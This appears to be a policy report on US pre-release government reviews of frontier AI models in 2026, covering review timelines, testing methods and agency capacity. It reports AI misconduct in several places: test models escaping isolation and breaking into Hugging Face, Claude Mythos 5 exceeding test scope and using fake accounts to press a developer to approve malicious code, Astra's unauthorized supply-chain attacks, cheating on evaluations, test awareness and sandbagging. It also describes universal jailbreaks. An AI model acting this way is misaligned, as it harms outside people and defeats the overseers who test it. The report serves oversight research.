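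The system card lists changes to the safeguards but attributes none to the US government. OpenAI's automated testing had found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after further work the same attack succeeded on none. The company also fixed every problem the four private firms reported.

The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results, finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported and put GPT-5.6 on general sale, even though the institute expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

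Anthropic had lost its models nearly four weeks earlier over a jailbreak it described as narrow. There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI's model appeared slightly weaker than Mythos 5, OpenAI had worked on the known attacks before launch, and American officials may have relied on evidence that neither company has published. But the government has never explained what standard it applied in either case, so a third developer could not have used these cases to predict whether its model would pass or how long it would wait.

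On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. That night, OpenAI announced a general launch for July 9 and immediately opened the preview to users worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

The White House disputed that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing of releases was up to the companies. Lutnick had spoken a week earlier of approving Fable, but Fable was under a legal control that Commerce had to remove, and GPT-5.6 was not. The review of GPT-5.6 therefore ended without a formal decision, and the clearance date in the table is the day an unnamed person told a reporter about the clearance.

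The length of the review depends on the starting point. It took 13 days from the start of the limited preview, 15 from the day Altman told his staff and about 44 from the first government preview. Under the order, the review ends when trusted partners get the model, and by then it had taken about a month. The two weeks that drew press attention came while partners had the model.

### GPT-6 Astra

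OpenAI's own safety work delayed Astra. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those models, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's safety rules. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The rules required stronger safeguards before the company went further, so it slowed development and warned that the release might be delayed.

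A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The administration had briefed companies on the new framework that same week, but they still had basic questions, including how long a review would take.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level but still gave no release date. The next day, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Altman said in an interview that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called it productive. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* did not give the review's dates or say which agency had done the testing.

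OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday, September 3, first to a limited set of organizations in its security program, Daybreak. The next day, an OpenAI executive wrote that the rollout had reached subscribers on the ordinary paid ChatGPT plan, Notebookcheck reported. Amazon's cloud customers got it on September 8, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). September 4 is the best date for general release because ordinary customers began to get access that day. Astra's most advanced hacking features remained restricted to a small group of testers.

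OpenAI attributed the delay to its work on safeguards. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company now monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted early use by its own staff.

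OpenAI did not credit any of these changes to the government or say whether the review found anything. The company restarted a large training run on August 28, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so it should not count toward the delay of this one.

If the review followed the August framework from the start, it lasted no more than about a month, because the White House finalized the framework in early August and Altman spoke of the review in the past tense on September 2. But it may have begun earlier, under OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI. It may also have taken place entirely while OpenAI was doing its own work, in which case it would not have delayed the company. Sacks says reviews are supposed to work this way, but the public record does not show whether this one did.

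The Astra case also suggests that classifying a model may take more than two weeks, even for its developer. OpenAI announced on August 7 that the model might be Critical and confirmed it on September 1, 25 days later. A two-week government review starting on August 7 would have ended on August 21, before OpenAI announced its conclusion. The company was also building safeguards during those weeks and may have reached its conclusion well before announcing it. But it had unlimited access to the model and the people who had trained it, and an outside tester would usually have less access to both.

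### Releases since September

Much less is public about the models that followed Astra. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on September 22. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and Google published a safety account of Gemini 4 Argon the next day. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. No dates of government access or clearance are known for any of these models.

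Review dates are also unknown for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and xAI's models. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that Google, xAI and Microsoft had given the government early access to models by June, and that Meta was the only holdout. Meta's staff attended the White House briefing on the framework in August, but it is not known whether the company then submitted Muse Wonder.

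A model's launch can be delayed for reasons other than government review. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro also missed its launch date, but reports attributed the delay to a coding problem. Counting every delay as review time would overstate how long the reviews took.

The lack of public disputes since the summer could mean that reviews have become routine and fit within developers' schedules. Altman predicted in July that the next one would be "much smoother". But it could also mean that companies have agreed not to discuss the reviews, or that the government is not reviewing some models.

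The last possibility matters most for smaller updates. A price comparison in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) shows that Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 by early September, and it released 5.2 about two months later. If each of these updates counts as a new frontier model, Anthropic could need several reviews a year for one product line; otherwise, a model could become considerably more capable over several updates after its only review. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so outsiders cannot tell whether such updates count.

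### How much the summer's dates prove

The Fable and GPT-5.6 cases are poor evidence about what a routine two-week review could do, though they make two weeks look feasible. Fable was back in 19 days, Mythos was partly back in 14, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13.

Both cases involved cabinet secretaries, who would not normally supervise software testing. Lutnick dealt with both companies, and Bessent took part in the talks with OpenAI, which kept its experts in Washington throughout. An ordinary reviewer could not get that much help for every model, but might also have less to negotiate. Cabinet secretaries can speed up a decision or delay it while they bargain over other things, as Anthropic's commitments about future models suggest.

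The lack of published criteria is a bigger problem. A deadline is informative to developers only if they know what testers are supposed to finish by then. In June and July, the reviews ended when officials were satisfied, and nobody outside the reviews knows which tests officials required or whether they skipped any to save time. Two weeks was long enough for the government to stop objecting, but that does not show that it completed an adequate set of tests.

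Both developers also had experience with this kind of testing. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. OpenAI's private testers had worked on many of its earlier launches and, according to the system card, did not have to start from scratch. A company submitting its first frontier model would have to set up secure access, explain its safeguards and learn what the testers wanted within the same two weeks.

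The better-documented reviews are those that became public disputes. The press would not have reported a review that ended quietly in five days, or one that took seven weeks while the developer kept its launch plans private. The average for the known reviews could therefore be higher or lower than the true average.

In all three cases, the developers kept changing their safeguards until shortly before release. Anthropic trained a new classifier while its models were offline. OpenAI fixed jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while testers were still finding them, and added protections to Astra during the weeks when the government was probably reviewing it. Testers who report on the first version they receive may describe safeguards that the public never gets, but if they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days to test it.

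## What testers can find out in two weeks

A government agency can measure a new model's hacking ability in less than a week if it already has a test built. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, a few days before OpenAI launched it. It takes much longer to find out how much a model helps a beginner, or whether it behaves well only because it has detected a test. A two-week review would leave some questions unanswered, and officials would have to decide which of them can wait until customers are using the model.

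### The steps of a test

Testers first need access to the model, usually in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They give it tools, such as a command line, and place it in an isolated network where it cannot harm anything real. Published accounts rarely mention how long this setup takes, but mistakes in it can be serious. AISI used to leave internet access on during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model at one point used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious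 code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. On October 1, it described other security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

Automated capability evaluations come next. The simplest are sets of hundreds of questions scored by a program, and testers can finish them in hours. Tests of a model as an agent, working alone with tools toward a goal, can take days. AISI's hardest agent test is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model has to take administrative control of the research department's computers without advice on how to do it. Earlier AISI networks contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

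GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take almost eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days.

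*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of this result, drawn from AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one set of Windows defenses because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. AISI therefore learned that both Astra models can break into a small, well-built network that nobody is watching, but not how they would do against an active defense or how much they would help a human attacker.

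The four days also exclude the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Testers can no longer use a test to tell which new model is more capable once every new model solves it, so they need to be building the next test before the next model arrives.

OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

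Some tests still include challenges that models fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models, reported that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level. The firm's difficulty labels are probably only a rough guide, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

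Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better tools, better prompts and more attempts, and it can completely change a result. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated how quickly models were progressing to longer hacking tasks under a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million. That limit may have been reasonable for the narrower tasks in the February estimate, but in Zero Energy it would have stopped a typical run after about 3% of the tokens the model needed, and one of the most capable hacking models in the world would have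 appeared to fail.

A success in a short test is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, and they need more days to find out. AISI noted that better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve even its Zero Energy results.

While the automated tests run, experts can probe the model by hand and follow up on promising leads, which a fixed test cannot do. OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI did not say how long this part of the work took, but its two announcements about Astra's hacking ability were 25 days apart.

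Safeguard evaluation needs a different version of the model, with its refusals, filters and monitoring switched on. Testers try to get dangerous help out of it and record what works. OpenAI planned two weeks of attacks by human testers for GPT-5.6, and four outside firms tested the model for more than a month. AISI often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak in it. Two weeks may therefore be plenty of time to find a weakness in a safeguard, but failing to find one in any fixed period doesn't prove that the safeguard is strong.

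The testers then have to check how the model reached its goal, because a success is not always genuine. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A person or a program has to go through the agent's transcript, which can run to many thousands of steps.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. A review of a single model would produce far fewer transcripts, but Anthropic had full access to its own records and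 still overlooked a break-in for about seven months.

Writing the report can take longer than testing the model. AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra and about two weeks after the model's launch. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of one Anthropic safety report 29 days after the date on the version it reviewed. A government reviewer could work faster because it can give the developer its findings privately, without preparing them for the public.

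If the testers find a serious flaw, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to check the repair. For Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier, CAISI's retest and negotiations all fit within 18 days. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran every jailbreak from its earlier testing to check that the old repairs still held, and started a new round of attacks. Repairs can also interfere with legitimate work, as Anthropic's classifier did, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to do so more than it ultimately wanted.

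Much less is public about how CAISI tests models. On May 5 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. In July, CAISI and AISI released a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The two offices also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release in late 2024, but those models were far less capable as agents, so the time those tests took is a poor guide to how long a test would take today.

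### A 14-day and a 30-day schedule

The schedules below are illustrations, and no agency has published one like them. The documented times come from different models and organizations, and several of the steps overlap.

| Step | Documented time | 14-day illustration | 30-day illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access and setup | Not published | Day 1 | Days 1–2 |
| Automated capability evaluations | 4 days for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy | Days 2–5 | Days 3–8 |
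| Elicitation | Not published separately | Days 2–8 | Days 3–14 |
| Expert probing | Part of OpenAI's 25-day assessment of Astra | Days 3–10 | Days 3–16 |
| Safeguard evaluation | 14 days planned for GPT-5.6; over a month for outside firms | Days 2–10 | Days 3–16 |
| Analysis | Not published separately | Days 5–12 | Days 5–26 |
| Report | 18 days from last test to publication for Zero Energy | Days 13–14 | Days 29–30 |
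| Fixes and retest | Up to 18 days for Fable 5 | No time set aside | Days 11–28 |

The 14-day schedule works only if nothing goes wrong. It gives the testers one day for setup, so the developer and the agency must already have agreed on security, accounts and computing power. The tests must be ready, and they must be too hard for the last model to pass. The schedule also assumes there are enough people to do several steps at once.

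Even then, a two-week review leaves no time to both fix flaws and retest the model. If testers find a serious flaw on day 10, they can describe it in their report, but the developer would have four days to fix it and the testers would have no time to attack the new version. In the 30-day schedule, testers pass on flaws as they find them, and the developer starts repairs on day 11. That leaves 18 days for fixes and retests, as many as Fable 5 needed, though a flaw found on day 16 would leave only 12.

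Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside evaluator METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, or two calendar weeks. It wanted to know how well the model could do AI research, since a model that does this well could speed up the development of its successors.

METR ran only a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to carry out an open-ended research project and write a report on it. Another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third tested reasoning about concepts. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also drew on its published work on earlier models. It called the result a preliminary assessment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

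Two weeks was enough for experienced evaluators to form a judgment, mostly from the developer's own figures. Government reviewers with the same amount of time would probably also have to rely on those figures for everything outside their specialty. That may be acceptable if they can rerun a sample of the developer's tests and get the same scores, but such a review would check the developer's work and fall well short of an independent investigation.

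### Questions that take longer

Long agent tasks take longer to test because the model needs time to do them. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR reported in June that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Models are also getting faster. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra in Zero Energy, and their launches were less than three months apart. If models speed up as quickly as the tasks grow, tests of the longest tasks may still fit into two weeks, though this isn't guaranteed for the next model.

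Testers cannot similarly speed up a study of how much a model helps novices. Researchers recruit people without expert training and randomly assign them to two groups, one that may use the model and one that has only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference in their success shows how much the model helped. Recruiting enough participants takes time, and the participants learn, make mistakes and try again at human speed. If the task involves laboratory work, some steps take a fixed number of days however many testers the agency employs.

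This matters less for the current American review, because a model that can break into a network by itself is dangerous whether or not it also teaches beginners. But officials who wanted to know whether a model helps people make biological weapons could not expect to finish such a study in two weeks.

Hidden misbehavior is harder still, because testers don't know what they are looking for or how often it happens. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent and AISI had done only 10, it would have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If another model did the same thing in one run out of 100, testers who made 43 runs would have about a 65% chance of missing it. They would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. A government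 can afford that and could fit the runs into two weeks by doing many at once, but checking 300 long transcripts would take longer than the runs themselves.

Explaining the behavior takes even longer. AISI disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on August 4 and published its investigation of the causes 80 days later, on October 23.

A model might also do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a poor score even less reassuring, because it could result from sandbagging as well as from weak elicitation. In December 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

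METR's review of part of an Anthropic report gives an idea of how much time and access such questions need. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. One section argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. It still came out on October 20, 67 days after the public report, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) dates to August 14.

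METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR reached this judgment about the company's evidence after months of work by both organizations. A government team with two weeks would be unlikely to reach a more certain answer unless it had much better access.

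Better access helps, but it can make the findings harder to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more internal information, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied four companies over a four-week assessment period and published the report about nine weeks after that period ended.

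These are publication dates, so they give only an upper limit on how long the analysis took. Some of the time probably went to editing, negotiation and other projects. Even so, only one review came close to two weeks, and in that one METR relied mainly on Anthropic's figures.

### Why a short test can mislead

Developers often keep training a model after they hand it over. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. After publishing that result, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's networks. It completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and the other network, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of 10, according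 to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

With only 10 attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three and six. Chance is less likely to explain the result on the industrial network, which no model had ever beaten. A reviewer who had cleared the first version as unable to attack industrial systems would have been wrong about the second, although both had the same name. A short review reduces this risk because the developer has less time to change the model during testing, but it also leaves less time to repeat the tests if the model changes.

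A model can also recognize that it is in a test and behave better than it would with customers. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated part of its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent inferred who was operating it, worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can find out that much can probably tell whether it is working for a safety tester.

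Nobody has a reliable way to correct for this. In their follow-up to the August incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reported that they also found newer models behaved better, but disagreed about the reason. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be "more prevalent than we believe".

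Tests of GPT-6 Astra also gave mixed results. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two sets of tests may have measured different tendencies, or Astra may have recognized that one was a test but not the other. A reviewer with time for only one would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

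AISI published that finding on September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's launch. The delay does not prove that a shorter test would have missed the behavior. Writing about the launch in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding noted that independent tests had already found the model going beyond its limits.

Safeguards can hold for a long time and then fail. Fable 5 withstood thousands of hours of attacks before its release, but within days of release the government heard of a way around its protections. Attackers may also exploit a mistake in how the safeguards were set up, which a tester who only looks for clever prompts would miss. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and it revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.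 A review of 14 or even 30 days might not have exposed that gap. Continued testing after release is more likely to catch such failures than another two weeks of testing before it.

### Whether even 30 days is enough

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued two weeks after the order was signed that 30 days was very little time (*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). Government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how best to fix it, and once they agree, the developer still needs time to put the fix in place. The center called this "a lot to resolve in the span of 30 days" and thought it was unclear what would happen if the period ended first.

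The Fable 5 case supports part of this argument. The restriction lasted 18 days, even though the flaw was narrow and the company had every reason to fix it quickly. A broad flaw that the developer disputed could easily use up 30 days and would almost certainly use up 14.

But the center, like much of the press, treats the 30 days as the whole period before broad release. Developers and officials can keep arguing and making fixes during the limited preview, as they did with GPT-5.6. The preview helps only if the developer chooses to have one and waits for the fixes before releasing the model broadly.

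Supporters of a short review can also reply that testers could start earlier, on an unfinished version. Anthropic has already promised the government earlier access. With an early version, testers could set up their systems, find out which tools bring out the model's abilities and look for weak points in its safeguards. When the final version arrived, they would only have to repeat the automated tests and the attacks that had worked before. The evidence from Zero Energy suggests that the capability part of this work could take less than a week.

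Mythos Preview improved between versions, which is a reason to insist on repeating the tests on the final version. In August, officials asked for models close to release, which makes sense if the government can see a model only once. If it can see the model twice, it would learn more from an early look and a short final test than from spending the same number of days on either version alone.

Another response is to automate more of the testing, and this has made good progress. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the results are precise enough, so testers can use their computing power where results are still uncertain. Another tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to read closely. In February, AISI described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so even safeguard testing no longer depends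 entirely on people.

These tools shorten the testing and some of the analysis, but they can miss things, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did. They also don't settle the disagreements that the Brennan Center worries about. Software can count how often a safeguard failed, but officials and the company still have to agree on how many failures are too many. If the government set that number before the test, they would have less to argue about afterward.

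Finally, reviewers could reuse results from a model's predecessor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that reviews under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a set of commitments that developers can sign, lets them skip the outside evaluation of a new model if they can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complied, based partly on comparable benchmark scores.

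GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol by only eight weeks, but a reviewer who carried over Sol's result on Zero Energy would have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not break into a hardened network. It did so in every run that it finished. Carrying GPT-6 Astra's result over to GPT-6.2 Astra would have given the right answer, because the newer model also succeeded every time.

Testers can therefore reuse an old result more safely if it found a dangerous ability. Later models in the same line usually keep that ability and often improve on it, while a finding that a model lacks the ability can be out of date within two months. Officials could assume that the next Astra model can break into such networks and spend those days on its safeguards instead.

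## When several models wait at once

A two-week review can't finish within two weeks of a model's arrival if the testers are still busy with another company's model. In 2026, the leading developers often released models within weeks or even days of one another. The wait then depends mostly on how many models arrive and how many reviews the government can run at once.

### What was waiting in June and in December

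For about a week in late June, the government was holding back two developers' models at once. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still under export controls when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 was still in its limited preview when the controls ended. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described GPT-5.6 on June 29 as waiting for government approval. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone* reported that Meta was under pressure to submit its models, and Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* predicted that other developers would face the same process.

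No published account shows that OpenAI waited because officials were busy with Anthropic. Lutnick negotiated with both companies, so his time may have been a bottleneck. The government also released Anthropic's models first, which is consistent with a queue but also with two unrelated disputes of similar length.

According to Tech Brew, the NSA was testing Mythos when the restrictions cut off its access, along with everyone else's.

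There is no official public list of the models pending in December. The best evidence comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, in which VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name or date them. They may include the ones from June, so his report doesn't establish that any model is waiting now. Two days later, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that the agency disputed a related story that it had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

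Anthropic has at least one unreleased model that it chose to hold back. In an essay on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until the company could improve its filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, added that Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a new model and might extend the delay in January. Government testers may be examining that model in the meantime, but Amodei does not suggest in the essay that Anthropic is waiting for them. Counting every late launch as a pending review would therefore wrongly include this one.

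### Customers waiting for approval

Customers also had to queue during the GPT-5.6 preview, when the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to an Altman memo quoted by Tech Brew. Customers abroad could not join the queue because OpenAI restricted the preview to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

The government later listed 28 clearance messages, an average of more than two a week. Each message may have covered several customers, and nobody has published how long any customer waited.

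To approve a customer, officials presumably check who it is and what it wants to do with the model. They do not have to test the model again. A 14-day limit on testing would therefore not shorten the wait for a hospital or bank seeking clearance, and neither would adding testers. A developer's model could pass every test, and the developer could still be unable to give it to most of the customers on its list.

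### How many models might need a review

The table counts models that officials could plausibly treat as covered and that four developers released, previewed or announced from April to early December 2026. A point release is an update within a generation, such as from 5.1 to 5.2. A variant is a smaller model in the same family, a specialized version, or the same model with different safeguards.

| Developer | New generations | Point releases | Variants |
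|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Two smaller GPT-5.6 models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.5 Pro (delayed) | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | None counted | None counted |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The count is a minimum because it leaves out models from xAI and Microsoft, as well as some smaller models. It is not public whether any of these models was formally covered.

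If only new generations need a review, the government faces seven or eight reviews a year at this pace. Adding point releases raises the number to 16 or 17, and adding variants raises it to 28 or 29. So the workload could vary almost fourfold depending on how officials define a new model. In the spring, Frazier and Rozenshtein counted six releases in three months, which would be 24 a year.

Reviewing a variant can take less work than reviewing a new model. One capability evaluation could cover both Fable and Mythos, and testers would only need to examine each model's safeguards separately. A small model in a family may fall below the NSA's threshold.

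### How many reviews the government can handle

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, has the longest record. NIST said in May that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. If the count began with CAISI's joint tests with the British institute in late 2024, that is about 27 a year. But the count may include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not say in the announcement how long any evaluation took. The evaluations may also have been much narrower than the review officials now want.

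CAISI's work has grown since then, but its staff probably has not. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements give it more models to test without adding testers, although they let evaluators from other agencies take part and allow testing in classified environments. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), officials told CAISI to take the announcement down soon after posting it, while the White House worked out its executive order. The order does not mention CAISI.

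By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said that staff had left and that the office had stopped publishing its findings. It put the budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In July, Axios had put it at $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. Axios also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan. If CAISI had to conduct 36 reviews a year on $10 million, it could spend about $280,000 on each, with nothing left for its other work.

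The White House also planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried about CAISI's independence, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

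The NSA has far more people than CAISI. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models in tests, which seems unfair to CAISI, given its 40 evaluations. Tens of thousands of people work at the compound around NSA headquarters, but nobody has said how many of them test AI models. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

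Having two agencies may not double the number of models the government can review at once. If CAISI reviews one company's model while the NSA reviews another's, the government can handle two at a time. If both have to examine every model, each developer waits for whichever agency is slower. In June, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test GPT-5.6, which suggests the second arrangement. The number of reviews the government can run at once can't be determined without knowing how the agencies divide the work and how many testers they have.

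### How a queue grows

The operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 that a simple rule connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it. Over a long enough period,

number in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system.

The models "in the system" include both those being tested and those waiting for a tester. Suppose that all 19 models in the table needed a review. They arrived over eight months, or about 2.4 a month. By Little's law, there would be an average of about 2.4 models in the system if each spent a month with the government, and about 1.1 if each spent 14 days. This holds whatever order officials take the models in. A 14-day limit reduces the number in the system only if the testers finish in 14 days.

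The time in the system has to be calculated separately, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Suppose 36 models a year arrive at random times. That is more than the table's total implies for a full year, which leaves some room for the companies it omits. A review takes a team two weeks on average, but many reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution). Each team works on one model at a time, and the teams take models in the order they arrive.

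One team would need 72 weeks to do each year's work, so it would fall about ten models further behind every year. The queue would keep growing, so there is no average wait to calculate.

Two teams have 104 weeks of working time between them and are busy for 69% of it. With two teams, the average time from submission to result is

2 weeks ÷ (1 − u²),

where u is the share of time the teams are busy. Here that comes to 3.8 weeks, of which 1.8 are spent waiting for a team to become free. A third team cuts the total to about 2.2 weeks, by a longer formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. By Little's law, the government would have an average of 2.7 models in hand with two teams and 1.6 with three.

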